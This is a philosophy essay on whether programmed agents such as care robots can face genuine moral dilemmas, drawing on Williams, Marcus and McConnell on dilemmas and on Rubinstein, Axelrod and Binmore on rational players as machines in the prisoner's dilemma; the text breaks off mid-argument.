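# Can Programmed Agents Face Genuine Moral Dilemmas?

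## What makes a moral dilemma genuine

In the strict sense, a moral dilemma is a situation in which an agent ought to do each of two things but cannot do both. Philosophers have mostly taken their examples from tragedy, war and medicine, with humans as the agents. Social robots, which work among people as carers, companions or tutors, can end up in situations with the same basic form.

Suppose two residents of a care home fall at the same moment one night, at opposite ends of a corridor, and each will die without quick help. The only help on the floor is a care robot, which can reach either resident in time but not both. Their injuries are equally bad, they are equally far from the robot, and its job is to look after both of them. It goes to one, and the other dies. Was the robot in a dilemma, or did it only look that way to the people who heard about it afterwards?

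The answer depends partly on what a machine is and whether it can owe anyone anything. It also depends on what a dilemma is, and philosophers disagree about that even when the agent is a person. The disagreement is easier to see if we replace the robot with a human night nurse.

### When a conflict has no answer

A moral requirement is something an agent morally ought to do, such that failing to do it without excuse is wrong. Moral requirements often conflict, but most conflicts are not genuine dilemmas. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates imagines someone who has borrowed a weapon from a friend who has since gone out of his mind. The borrower ought to return the weapon and ought to protect people from harm, but almost everyone would agree that preventing harm comes first. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, the philosopher Terrance McConnell therefore defines a genuine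 moral dilemma as a conflict in which the agent ought to do each of two things, can do either but not both, and neither requirement overrides the other.

An apparent dilemma, by contrast, has a right answer, which the agent does not know or finds hard to accept. Jean-Paul Sartre's student is the usual test case. The Germans had killed his brother in 1940, and he wanted to join the Free French and fight, but his mother lived with him and had no other consolation. Perhaps he only lacked information, and ought to have gone if he could have known that he would make a real difference at the front, or stayed if he could have known that he would make none. Other readers think the two obligations were equally strong and that no information about the consequences would have helped him.

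The same distinction applies to the care home case. Suppose one of the residents would have lasted long enough for the nurse to reach both, but she could not tell which. Then the right thing to do was to start with the other resident, and her problem was ignorance. If the residents did not differ in this way, she had nothing left to find out. Everyone in the debate accepts that some conflicts come from ignorance. They disagree about whether requirements ever conflict in a way that has no right answer.

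Examples alone will not settle this. A defender of dilemmas may challenge anyone who denies that a case is a real dilemma to say what the student should have done. McConnell (1978), in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, declines the challenge, and seems entitled to. Historians and physicists often have evidence for each of two rival hypotheses, and nobody infers from their uncertainty that neither is correct. The comparison is somewhat weaker, however, when the case has been built so that there is no difference between the options to discover.

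Ranking all moral rules in order of importance would not guarantee an answer, for two reasons. First, no fixed ranking is believable, since preventing harm usually matters more than keeping a promise, but a grave promise can outweigh a trivial harm. Second, a single rule sometimes produces both requirements. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a concentration camp guard tells a mother to choose which of her two children will live, and says both will die if she refuses. Her duty to save her child applies to each of them, so ranking that duty against other rules cannot settle which child to save. The care home case is symmetrical in the same way. Ruth Barcan Marcus used a very similar case, which Greenspan (1983) recounts, in which a doctor ought to save each of two patients equally in need of him but cannot save both. Her paper "Moral Dilemmas and Consistency" (1980) is one of the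 main defences of genuine dilemmas.

Opponents of dilemmas have a good reply, which is that the nurse's requirement, all things considered, is disjunctive: she ought to help one resident or the other. If two swimmers are drowning and a bystander can save only one, few people would say that she does wrong whichever she saves. Someone who can afford only one worthwhile donation does not fail morally by not giving to other good charities. On this view, the nurse did everything she was morally required to do, so her case, though terrible, is not a dilemma.

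The nurse's obligation to the resident who died may have remained in force. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, in the encyclopedia entry *Moral Dilemmas*, warns against confusing an overridden requirement with a cancelled one. An overridden requirement can keep enough force to justify an apology, just as a weaker physical force still pulls against a stronger one. If that is true of overridden requirements, it should also be true of a requirement that is only tied with another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lisa Tessman goes further and argues that some requirements are non-negotiable, in the sense that breaking them imposes a loss that no one should have to bear and no benefit can make up for. If the nurse had a requirement of that kind to each resident, saving one did not fulfill the obligation to the other.

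The main dispute is whether the nurse did anything wrong in leaving the second claim unmet. An opponent can deny that she did while granting that the claim keeps some force. The care home is a fairly easy case for the opponent, because both of the nurse's options are good deeds. In Sophie's case every option looks forbidden, so it is much harder to accept "do one or the other" as a description of her duty.

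### The argument from logic

Kant, Mill and W. D. Ross all assumed that a sound moral theory would leave no room for genuine dilemmas. One reason is that a theory that requires the nurse to go both left and right fails to guide her. Another is the suspicion that dilemmas are incoherent, although the description of a dilemma contains no contradiction. "She ought to help the first resident" contradicts "it is not the case that she ought to help the first resident", but not "she ought to help the second". Marcus made the related point that a set of rules is consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them. "Help every resident who falls" meets this test, since in some worlds residents fall one at a time.

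The contradiction appears only with the help of two further principles. Write A for helping the first resident and B for helping the second.

1. The nurse ought to do A.
2. The nurse ought to do B.
3. She cannot do both A and B.
4. If she ought to do A and ought to do B, then she ought to do A and B together. (Philosophers call this the agglomeration principle.)
5. If she ought to do A and B together, then she can do A and B together. (This is an instance of "ought implies can".)
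6. So, from 1, 2 and 4, she ought to do A and B together.
7. So, from 5 and 6, she can do A and B together, which contradicts 3.

Lines 1 to 3 just describe the dilemma. Opponents conclude that the three can never all be true. Fives (2024) restates the reasoning for Agamemnon, the Greek commander who must sacrifice his daughter so that his fleet can sail for Troy. On this reasoning, if both principles hold, one of the two demands on him loses its force entirely, so he never faced a real dilemma.

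Defenders keep lines 1 to 3 and give up a principle. E. J. Lemmon and Roger Trigg gave up "ought implies can". Bernard Williams gave up agglomeration in "Ethical Consistency" (1965), and Bas van Fraassen later did the same. Williams argues that people who face such a conflict think they ought to do *each* thing, not that they ought to do *both*. "Can" behaves in the same way, since the nurse can do each but not both. This seems right as a description of what the nurse in that corridor thinks.

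However, rejecting agglomeration altogether would also block inferences we want to keep. Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, borrows an example from the logician John Horty. Smith ought by law to fight in the army or perform alternative service, and as a pacifist he ought not to fight. Plainly he ought to perform alternative service, but the standard derivation of that conclusion needs agglomeration to combine the two requirements. Beirlaen proposes a restricted rule that combines two requirements only if the agent can meet both. This rule combines Smith's requirements but not the nurse's, so line 6 does not follow.

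That answers the argument above, but another argument gets less attention and is probably stronger. It assumes that no act is both obligatory and forbidden, and that whatever an obligatory act unavoidably brings with it is also obligatory. The nurse ought to help the second resident, and in her situation that unavoidably brings with it not helping the first. So she ought not to help the first. But she also ought to help the first, so helping the first is both obligatory and forbidden. This argument doesn't use agglomeration, so restricting agglomeration doesn't answer it. Most defenders of genuine dilemmas who answer it reject the second principle.

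They would have to weaken the principle anyway if they want Beirlaen's rule. Suppose the nurse ought to help the first resident. Then, by the same principle, she ought to either help the first resident or switch off the corridor lights. She also ought to help the second resident. She can meet both requirements by helping the second resident and switching off the lights, so the restricted rule combines them. But since she cannot help both residents, she can satisfy the combination only by switching off the lights, and so she ought to switch them off. The same reasoning would make a duty of anything else she could do while helping the second resident. This absurd result disappears if obligations pass only to what follows from them by logic alone, as in Beirlaen's version of the principle, and not to what follows given facts such as the length of the corridor.

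A consistent logic for dilemmas therefore seems possible, but only if we give up some principles that seemed obvious. Whether we should give them up depends on the reasons for believing in dilemmas in the first place. Defenders need a reason beyond the fact that these principles rule dilemmas out, because opponents can use the same conflict to reject dilemmas. Defenders have usually pointed to how people feel and act after they have chosen.

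### What remains after the choice

Williams approached the subject through psychology. In an essay reprinted in his collection *Problems of the Self*, he compares conflicts between two "oughts" with conflicts between beliefs and conflicts between desires. If a man finds out that two of his beliefs cannot both be true, at least one of them starts to weaken, and once he decides that one is false he no longer holds it. But finding out that he cannot satisfy two desires weakens neither, and the one he gives up may come back later as regret for what he missed.

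Williams thought moral conflicts resemble conflicts of desire in that someone torn between two obligations is not trying to find the false one and get rid of it. He may act for the best, be convinced that he did, and still regret what he left undone or try to "make it up" to the people he let down. In the worst cases, he may not even have the comfort of believing he acted for the best. In Williams's telling, Agamemnon lies awake from certainty rather than doubt, knowing that he did not do the better thing "because there was no better thing to be done".

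Moral residue is whatever an agent still owes, or fittingly feels, after making the best available choice, whether regret, apology or compensation. Marcus gave guilt a large place in it and, according to the abstract on PhilArchive, held that guilt can still be appropriate in a genuine dilemma. Nair (2015), in *Moral dilemmas*, sets out the resulting argument. Guilt is appropriate only if the agent ought to have done otherwise, and in some hard cases it is appropriate whatever the agent does. In those cases, then, the agent ought to have done otherwise whatever she did, which means she was in a genuine dilemma.

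The main reply is still the one in McConnell's 1978 paper, which separates regret from remorse. Regret is fitting whenever something good is lost or something bad happens, even if nobody could have prevented it. Remorse, like guilt, includes the belief that one has done wrong. An army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic will feel intense regret for the pain she causes, and she will be right to think that she did nothing wrong. Nobody doubts that the nurse should feel something when she meets the family of the resident she did not reach. Opponents of dilemmas can explain this feeling if it is regret. The argument succeeds if the feeling is guilt, but insisting that guilt is fitting assumes that she did wrong, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

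Neither the intensity of the nurse's feeling nor the nurse's apology shows whether the feeling is guilt or regret. Regret can be as intense as guilt, and an apology can follow a right action. Ross held that someone who rightly breaks a minor promise to help a person in need should still make it up to the person he promised. Simon Blackburn's example involves no conflict of duties: a coach who rightly picks Agnes for the team and leaves out Belinda will still take Belinda aside and encourage her. Even guilt seems to occur without wrongdoing. McConnell describes a careful driver, Bill, whose car kills a boy who has sledged out under it from a side street. Bill is not at fault, but most people would find it hard to understand if he felt only detached regret and thought no apology was due.

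Part of the disagreement is about what calling an act "wrong" implies. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (Sayre-McCord, 2013) defines a genuine dilemma as a situation in which anything the agent does would be an appropriate ground for blame or guilt. This standard is demanding, and it is hard to believe that the nurse's situation meets it. If an act is wrong whenever it leaves some claim unmet, dilemmas are much easier to find but, as Sayre-McCord observes, they also matter less.

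McConnell also gives a positive argument. People in hard conflicts ask for advice beforehand and wonder afterwards whether they did the right thing, and both seem reasonable. But in a genuine dilemma the agent has nothing to ask about, since she already knows that she ought to do each thing and will fail at one. Defenders of genuine dilemmas can answer that she does not know whether her dilemma is genuine or only apparent, so it is sensible to check. McConnell replies that if nobody can ever tell the difference, agents must treat every conflict as though it had an answer, and then it is unclear what reason anyone has to believe that genuine dilemmas exist.

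This works quite well for Sartre's student and rather badly for the care home. The nurse has no use for advice about which resident to choose. She knows that nothing separates them, and if she lies awake it will not be because she suspects that the other door was the right one. In a symmetrical case the opponent has to fall back on the disjunctive requirement, and the question becomes whether "help one or the other" really covers everything she owed. The argument from residue does not show that it fails to. McConnell's reply does not show that it succeeds, since it establishes only that regret can be fitting without wrongdoing, and a defender can accept that and still believe that the second resident had a claim on her which she failed to meet. (Whether anything like residue could attach to a machine is a separate matter.)

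### Why the Prisoner's Dilemma is something else

The prisoner's dilemma, from game theory, often comes up when people compare rational agents with machines because it is about choice under fixed rules. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied puzzles with this structure at the Rand Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the name and the prison story. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a version in which the police hold two bank robbers, Tanya and Cinque, in separate cells. Each can stay silent or confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can bring only minor firearms charges.

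The payoffs below fit the story. Tanya's payoff comes first in each pair, and higher numbers are better. Game theorists usually call silence "cooperating" (with the other prisoner, not with the police) and confession "defecting".

| | Cinque stays silent | Cinque confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Tanya stays silent** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Tanya confesses** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Cinque stays silent, Tanya gets 3 by staying silent too and 5 by confessing. If he confesses, she gets 0 by staying silent and 1 by confessing. Confessing is therefore the better move whatever the other player does, so it *dominates* silence. The same reasoning holds for Cinque, so both confess and get 1, though both would have preferred the 3 they could have had by staying silent. The result is also an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by departing from it alone. Only the order of the rewards matters, not the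 exact numbers. Confessing alone must bring the highest reward, followed by mutual silence, then mutual confession, then staying silent alone.

A social dilemma is a game in which each player's individually best choice leads to a result worse for all. It can arise even when no player is selfish. Moore's 1985 article "The Martyr's Dilemma", reprinted on his page *The Prisoner's Dilemma*, builds the same kind of game out of two people who care only about others. A grenade lands in a dugout between A and B, with a third person, C, further off. If A and B both leap clear, all three are injured. If one of them throws himself on the grenade, he dies, the other is injured and C is unharmed. If both do it, both are seriously injured and C is unharmed.

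Each martyr ignores his own fate and ranks the outcomes by what happens to the other two. From least bad to worst, these are one person injured, two injured, one seriously injured, and one dead. If B leaps clear, A's sacrifice leaves one other person injured instead of two. If B throws himself on the grenade and A joins him, B is seriously injured instead of killed. Sacrifice is the dominant choice for each man, so both sacrifice themselves, and the result is worse by both men's rankings than if both had jumped away. Moore concluded that the Prisoner's Dilemma is morally neutral. Tilley, in *Prisoner's Dilemma from a Moral Point of View* (1996), likewise rejects the claim that the game can arise only between players who feel little or no sympathy for each other.

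So kind players can still face this game, and their kindness does not make it a moral dilemma. The conflict in the table is between what each player achieves by choosing well and what the two could have achieved together. Neither player faces two conflicting requirements, since each, like Tanya, has one ranking of outcomes and one move that serves it best.

To put Tanya in a moral dilemma, we have to add something that the payoff table leaves out. Suppose she promised Cinque that she would never testify against him, but she also has a sick child at home who depends on her staying out of prison. She may then have two conflicting moral requirements, and it is an open question whether either overrides the other. The payoffs could be the same as before, so someone who saw only the four pairs of numbers could not tell whether she had these obligations.

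## Whether a rational player in game theory is a programmed machine

A short program can play Tanya's part in the prisoner's dilemma. It compares her two rows and returns "confess" because confessing has the higher payoff in both columns. A rational Tanya gets the same result from the same numbers, and it is hard to say what she does that the program does not. According to *modern and postmodern challenges to game theory* (2017), a theorist who assumes perfect information can view the players as "identical computers running the same software". That is a critic's remark, but some game theorists have deliberately built their models this way. If they are right to do so, any conclusion about whether programs can face moral dilemmas also applies to rational players.

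### A player as a function

Two systems are functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every input, whatever goes on inside them. The argument that a rational player is equivalent to a machine starts with three fixed things about the player: her preferences among outcomes, her beliefs about the situation (including what the others will do), and her decision rule, which is usually to pick the option with the best expected result. Together these determine what she does in every situation she could meet, so her choice is a mathematical function of her situation. If there is a step-by-step method for computing this function, a machine can follow it and be functionally equivalent to the player.

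The claim is about an idealised player, and real people often fall short of the ideal. Rubinstein's *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (1998) describes an experiment in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One response would save 200 for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Of the people who read this version, 72 percent chose the certain option. Another group read the same two responses described by how many would die, and 78 percent chose the gamble. A rational player would treat the two descriptions alike, so showing that rational players are programs would not show that people are programs.

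A rational player may be a kind of program, but many programs are not rational players. Rubinstein gives the example of a procedure that sorts the options alphabetically and picks the better of the first and last. Suppose it ranks b above a, and a above c. Offered a, b and c, it picks a, because it never compares b with the others. Offered only a and b, it picks b. No single ranking of the options could produce both choices, yet the procedure is easy to program.

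### From preferences to numbers

Game theorists represent a player's preferences with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome so that the player always chooses the option with the highest expected number. These numbers summarize the player's choices and are not amounts of pleasure or money.

For choices that involve no risk, Rubinstein uses a single consistency condition: if the option a player picks from a large menu is also on a smaller menu drawn from it, she picks it there too. She prefers a to b if she picks a when offered only those two. If she prefers a to b and b to c, she must pick a from all three, since picking b would conflict with her choice between a and b, and picking c would conflict with her choice between b and c. The condition then requires her to pick a over c as well. Her choices between pairs therefore form a single ranking, and we can number the options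 from lowest to highest, though at this stage the numbers indicate only their order.

Risk requires more. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory as a discipline in the 1940s, showed that four axioms are enough:

- *Completeness.* For any two options, the player prefers one or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity.* If she prefers a to b and b to c, she prefers a to c.
- *Continuity.* If b lies between a and c in her ranking, some gamble between a and c is exactly as good to her as b.
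- *Independence.* If she prefers a to b, she also prefers a gamble that offers a to an otherwise identical gamble that offers b.

A player who satisfies all four behaves as though she were maximising the expected value of some set of numbers, and only the zero point and unit of the scale are arbitrary. To find Tanya's numbers, we give her best outcome, going free, a 5 and her worst, the long sentence, a 0. Then we ask her what chance of going free, if she would otherwise get the long sentence, is as good as being sure of a firearms conviction. If she says 60 percent, the conviction gets 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 0 = 3. If a 20 percent chance is as good to her as prison with early parole, that outcome gets 1. These are the payoffs in her table. When she played once and had a dominant move, only their order mattered, but in repeated games their size matters too.

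Under the completeness axiom, a player ranks every pair of options. Some philosophers infer that an agent with a utility function can never be in a dilemma. Whether or not that follows, completeness is an assumption about the player that von Neumann and Morgenstern did not prove.

### Players that really are machines

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to send him computer programs that would play the prisoner's dilemma against each other repeatedly, with the same payoffs as in Tanya's table. Fourteen entries arrived, and he added a program that moved at random. The winner was Tit for Tat, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Axelrod circulated the results and held a second tournament with 62 entries, and Tit for Tat won again.

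Tit for Tat won the tournament without ever beating an opponent head to head. In a 200-round match against a program that always defects, it gets 0 points in the first round and 1 in each of the rest, so it loses 199 to 204. But two copies of Tit for Tat earn 600 points each, while two constant defectors earn only 200 each. A program that does well with cooperative partners can therefore lose narrowly to the others and still finish first. The scoring worked as it would have if people had played every round by hand, which is some support for the equivalence between a rational player and a programmed machine, although people had devised the strategies beforehand.

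Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, made machines part of the theory by having each player choose a finite automaton, a simple abstract machine, to play an endlessly repeated game for them. The automaton has a finite number of states, including a starting state. One rule assigns a move to each state, and another determines the next state from the current state and the other player's last move. Tit for Tat needs two states, as does the "grim" strategy, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever.

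| Machine | State | Move | Next state if the other cooperates | Next state if the other defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit for Tat** | 1 (start) | cooperate | 1 | 2 |
| | 2 | defect | 1 | 2 |
| **Grim** | 1 (start) | cooperate | 1 | 2 |
| | 2 | defect | 2 | 2 |

The two machines differ in one cell. Nobody could tell them apart against a partner who never defects, but they are not functionally equivalent, because they would respond differently to a partner who defected once and then went back to cooperating. Functional equivalence requires the same behaviour for all possible inputs, including those that never arrive. The internal states can differ, so an engineer could add a superfluous second defecting state to the grim machine without changing its behaviour in any possible match.

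Suppose both players use the grim machine. Each values a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now, where δ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. (We can also read δ as the probability of another round.) A player who keeps cooperating gets 3 in every round. A player who defects gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, since the other machine will defect from then on and the best response is to defect too.

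Cooperating: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

Defecting: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good if 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. With δ at 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14. With δ at 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting about 5.7. Waiting a few rounds before defecting doesn't change the threshold, because the player faces the same comparison then. If both players use Tit for Tat, cooperation holds only if δ is at least 2/3, because a player can defect once, accept one round of punishment and return to mutual cooperation, gaining 2 now and losing 3 in the next round.

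A threat built into a two-state machine is enough to get both players to cooperate, even if neither has a conscience or likes the other. Both prefer this result to mutual defection, and they could not reach it by playing only once.

Rubinstein's article is best known for showing that the result is fragile. He supposed that players care first about their average payoff and, between machines that earn the same, prefer the one with fewer states. When two grim machines meet, neither ever enters its defecting state, so each player can delete that state without lowering their payoff. But a machine without it always cooperates, and the other player can exploit it. Cooperation between two copies of Tit for Tat breaks down in the same way. The patterns that remain are constant defection and taking turns exploiting each other, and both give each player less than steady cooperation would.

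This result assumes that players can simplify their machines during the game. If they must instead choose a machine at the start and keep it, two machines that defect for a while and then cooperate can be in equilibrium, because each uses its punishing state in the opening rounds. Rubinstein and Abreu (1988) analyse this version in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata* and find that even here, the players' preference for simple machines strongly restricts the form an equilibrium can take.

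These models, however, contain two agents on each side. One is the automaton, which follows its table. The other is the rational player of ordinary theory, who compares automata, counts their states and chooses one. Nachbar and Zame, in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, found that a machine cannot always do the choosing. For every strategy that an automaton can play, some automaton plays a best reply, but there may be no automaton that can find that reply. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory, can always find it. But if the opponent may also use a Turing machine, even a Turing machine may not be enough, because in games such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma some computable strategies have no computable best reply.

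### Machines that must predict each other

Tanya's choice is simple because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the argument for confessing requires each prisoner to know only her own payoffs. In most games, a player's best choice depends on what the others will do, and they are also trying to predict each other's choices.

The economist Ken Binmore thought that game theorists had passed over this difficulty. In *Modeling Rational Players*, Binmore (1987) says that it is easy to name at least ten rival notions of equilibrium, each with a serious claim to be the right one for games in which moves reveal information. The second part of the paper (Binmore 1988) explores what follows if the players are computing machines. Such a machine would need some way to get information about its opponent, and Rubinstein borrows Binmore's picture of a player whose type is written on his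 forehead. In computing terms, each machine receives the other's program as input.

No machine can always find the best reply, even if it can read its opponent's program. Take a game in which two players each choose a or b and get nothing unless they match. Suppose a perfectly rational program, R, can read any opponent's program and always stop with the best reply, which in this game is the matching move. We can then write a program, S, that runs R on S's own program to find out what R will do, and then makes the other move. (A program can obtain its own text, as Rubinstein shows.) If R plays a against S, then S plays b, so R should have played b. The same reasoning applies if R plays b. If R never stops calculating, it makes no move at all. So R is not perfectly rational, and the same argument works against any other program.

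*Some notes on Church's thesis and the theory of games* contains a similar impossibility result that holds even when every machine in the game is economically optimising. This answers the objection that S looks like a cheat because it gains nothing by spoiling the match.

It is tempting to conclude that rational players are not machines after all, since they would have to do something that no machine can. This is correct about the ideal player, but it doesn't separate people from machines, because a human player facing an opponent with an accurate simulation of her would also be wrong every time. Prediction can fail without any computers in the story, too. *Impossibility of predicting* (2012) describes very simple games of incomplete information in which rational players almost never learn to predict each other, even approximately. (The philosopher Peter Danielson put mutual reading to a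 better use, in programs that cooperate only with programs that will cooperate with them.)

In *Digital Humanism and the Limits of AI*, the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin goes further and takes a related result, Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, to support the view that human insight is not algorithmic. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some arithmetical truths unproved. Most logicians are unconvinced by this use of the theorem. It applies to consistent systems, and nobody has shown that human reasoners are consistent, or that they can see truths about themselves that an equivalent machine could not.

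### Where rationality runs out

A much less exotic difficulty seems to me more serious for the slogan that rational players are programs. The matching game has two equilibria, one where both players choose a and one where both choose b. If the first player prefers to meet at a and the second at b, each can know everything about the other's preferences and still have no reason to expect one equilibrium rather than the other. Rubinstein observes that a player here needs to know how her opponent thinks. If he always goes for his highest payoff, she should give way, but he may do that only against opponents he considers weak, and then she has to know what he thinks of her.

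For a starker version, suppose that two identical robots are waiting side by side in the middle of the care home's corridor when the two residents fall at opposite ends. Both residents will live if the robots go in different directions. There are two equally good ways to do this, and nothing in the robots' goals favours either. If the robots run the same program on the same information, they will both go to the same resident and the other will die. Nobody is in a moral dilemma here, since it is obvious what ought to happen, but maximising expected utility doesn't determine which robot should go where.

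If each robot picks a direction at random, both residents survive half the time. If an engineer paints a 1 on one robot and a 2 on the other, and adds the rule that robot 1 goes left, both residents survive every time. The theory of rational choice did not supply the numbers or the rule.

Randomising raises a small technical problem. Some games have no equilibrium unless players randomise. If one player wins when two coins match and the other wins when they differ, the only equilibrium is for each to show heads with probability one half. A function from situations to definite choices cannot represent this strategy. Two finite automata cannot sustain it either because, as Rubinstein notes, their play eventually falls into a cycle. The problem is easily fixed by having the function give probabilities instead of choices and connecting the machine to a source of random numbers, just as people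 in the same position would do well to toss a coin.

Gaps also appear in situations that rational players are never supposed to reach. Suppose both players know the prisoner's dilemma will last exactly ten rounds. Both defect in the tenth round because there are no later rounds to influence. Since cooperating in the ninth can't change what happens in the tenth, both defect there too, and so on back to the first. Now suppose the other player cooperates in round one, which by this reasoning a rational player would not do. He may be irrational, or he may be signalling something. Binmore argues in *Rationality and Backward Induction* that rational players would not necessarily keep defecting after such a surprise, and he believes that this is now generally accepted. A program still needs an instruction for round two, and the axioms of utility theory do not provide one.

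A rational player is equivalent to a programmed machine when her preferences, beliefs and decision rule are fully specified, including how she breaks ties and what she does when surprised. The exceptions occur in endless games, which have more possible strategies than there are programs, but nobody could write down or follow the extra strategies. Rationality alone isn't enough, because several different programs are often consistent with it. The fully specified player is the relevant one for questions about robots, because someone has to finish a robot's program before it can operate.

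### What the numbers leave out

Amartya Sen's "Rational Fools" (1977) is probably the best-known attack on the rational player by an economist. Sen retells an old joke about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy lets the second choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first boy complains, the second asks which apple he would have taken. The first boy says the small one, and the second replies that the first has nothing to complain about, because that is the one he got.

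The joke depends on Sen's distinction between sympathy and commitment. Someone acts from sympathy when another person's welfare affects her own, so that she feels better if he does well. She acts from commitment when she does something because she thinks it right, even if it lowers her own welfare. If the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, he has lost nothing, since his friend is happy. His anger suggests that he would have taken it because he thought whoever chooses first should leave the better one, and he expected his friend to follow the same rule. A record of his choices would look the same in both cases. Sen objects that economists use a single preference ordering to represent a person's interests, her welfare, her view of what ought to happen and her actual behaviour, as if these could never differ.

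Game theorists usually reply that the consequences of a game can include anything that matters to the players. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives winning money and feeling guilty as examples, and adds that the theory is concerned only with how the players evaluate such consequences. If fairness matters to the boy, getting the small apple after a fair choice is a different outcome from getting it after his friend has grabbed the large one, and the two should have different numbers.

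I think this works as a defence of the mathematics, but it gives Sen most of what he wanted. We can always adjust the numbers after the fact. Rubinstein similarly observes that we can always explain a single decision by supposing that the person took the option she considered best. But if a number goes up whether the boy acts from principle or from affection, we can't use it to tell which motive he had. Nor could we tell from Tanya's payoffs whether she stayed silent out of fondness for Cinque or because of her promise to him.

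In "Economic Rationality as a Software Program", a chapter of *Digital Humanism*, Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld (2022) say that software is ideally suited to economic optimisation. They illustrate this with the ship's computer in the film *Alien*, which has orders to bring a dangerous creature home even if the crew die as a result. They also describe a more ordinary case, in which an employee at an insurance company misunderstood a customer and entered the wrong policy. For weeks the company's software collected payments, sent reminders and threatened legal action, even though every person the customer spoke to agreed that it was a mistake. Nobody at the company was insisting on its interests, though the letters read as if somebody were.

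The chapter is about companies and their software, and its main recommendation is that optimisation should stay subordinate to human purposes. It does not show that the players of game theory are programs, but the insurance case does show that behaviour can look like the pursuit of an interest even when no one has decided to pursue it. In the following chapter, Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld claim that AI systems never act for reasons of their own. If that is right, a program could make all the same choices as the indignant boy and still have nothing to be indignant about.

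*Digital Humanism and the Limits of AI* supports this with John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment from 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room and follows English instructions for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. People outside cannot tell his answers from a native speaker's. Nida-Rümelin's essay treats the room as functionally equivalent to someone who understands Chinese, even though the room does not understand it. Critics have long replied that even if the man doesn't understand Chinese, the whole system of man, rules and symbols might. Both sides can accept that it takes an argument to get from giving the same answers to understanding, and it takes at least as much of one to get from making the same choices to having the same obligations.

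### Choice without deliberation

Economists' older answer to the complaint that their model leaves out reasons is that it was never meant to include them. In the traditional view, as Rubinstein presents it, economists want to know what people choose, and a model can describe choices correctly without describing the thinking behind them. He mentions a shopper who always spends a fixed share of her income on each of two goods. She may be following a rule of thumb, but her purchases are the same as those of someone maximising a certain utility function.

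Another of his examples, taken from the economist Herbert Simon, shows how little a utility function can have to do with what a person thinks. An employer goes through job applicants in alphabetical order and hires the first whose test score is high enough. She never compares two applicants. Yet her choices pass the consistency test, at least if she also has a suitable rule for days when nobody scores high enough. We can therefore describe her as choosing the top applicant in a fixed ranking. That ranking puts Adams, who has an adequate score, above Young, who has a brilliant one, though she has no opinion about which of them is better.

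This is a good defence of the model as a tool for prediction. Rubinstein himself doubts that it goes far enough, partly because few realistic ways of deciding are consistent in the required sense, and partly because he thinks economists should care whether their assumptions are plausible. The defence also works less well once we start building agents. Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, points out that people hope to use game theory to engineer artificial agents as well as to understand human ones. The employer's utility function is an observer's summary of her behaviour, whereas a robot's may be a line in its code and the reason it goes left. The employer and the robot could be functionally equivalent even though the utility function explains only the robot's behaviour.

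More importantly for moral dilemmas, anyone who defends the model by saying that it describes only choices has to accept that it leaves out everything else about the player. Suppose that a fully specified rational player and a program are functionally equivalent. If being in a moral dilemma depends only on how an agent's choices vary with its situation, then either both can face moral dilemmas or neither can.

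An economist could model the night nurse as a rational player, with a complete ranking of her options and a rule for breaking ties. She is indifferent between the two residents, and she goes to whichever door she happens to be facing. The model gets her choice exactly right but leaves out what she owed the resident who died, and nobody would conclude from this that she owed him nothing. Many people would say that rational players and programs cannot face moral dilemmas, since their ranking and tie-breaking rule mean that they always do something. If that is true, it may only be because the model leaves out whatever makes a person like the nurse subject to dilemmas. To conclude that the robot cannot face one, we would need a further reason to think that, in its case, the model leaves out nothing that matters.

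## The argument that a program always has an answer

When the two residents fall, the care robot's program runs and the robot turns left or right. Many people conclude that a program, unlike the night nurse, can never be in a genuine dilemma, because a dilemma is a conflict without an answer and a program always has an answer. If they are right, we have a reason to treat the robot differently from the nurse, even if they behave the same way. But the idea is surprisingly hard to turn into an argument. It has at least three versions, which start from quite different facts about computers.

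### Dice and unambiguous results

In a chapter on why AI systems fail at moral dilemmas, Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld describe a dilemma much as Williams did, as a conflict in which both obligations remain in force and the agent is in a sense guilty whatever she does. One of their examples is Williams's story of Jim, a traveller in South America who comes upon twenty captives about to be shot. The officer in charge offers Jim a deal: if he shoots one captive, the rest will go free. Jim must either become a killer or, in Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld's view, be responsible for twenty deaths.

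Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. In a genuine dilemma neither obligation gives way, and the agent cannot roll dice to choose between them.
2. The agent has to deliberate, and no algorithm can carry out moral deliberation.
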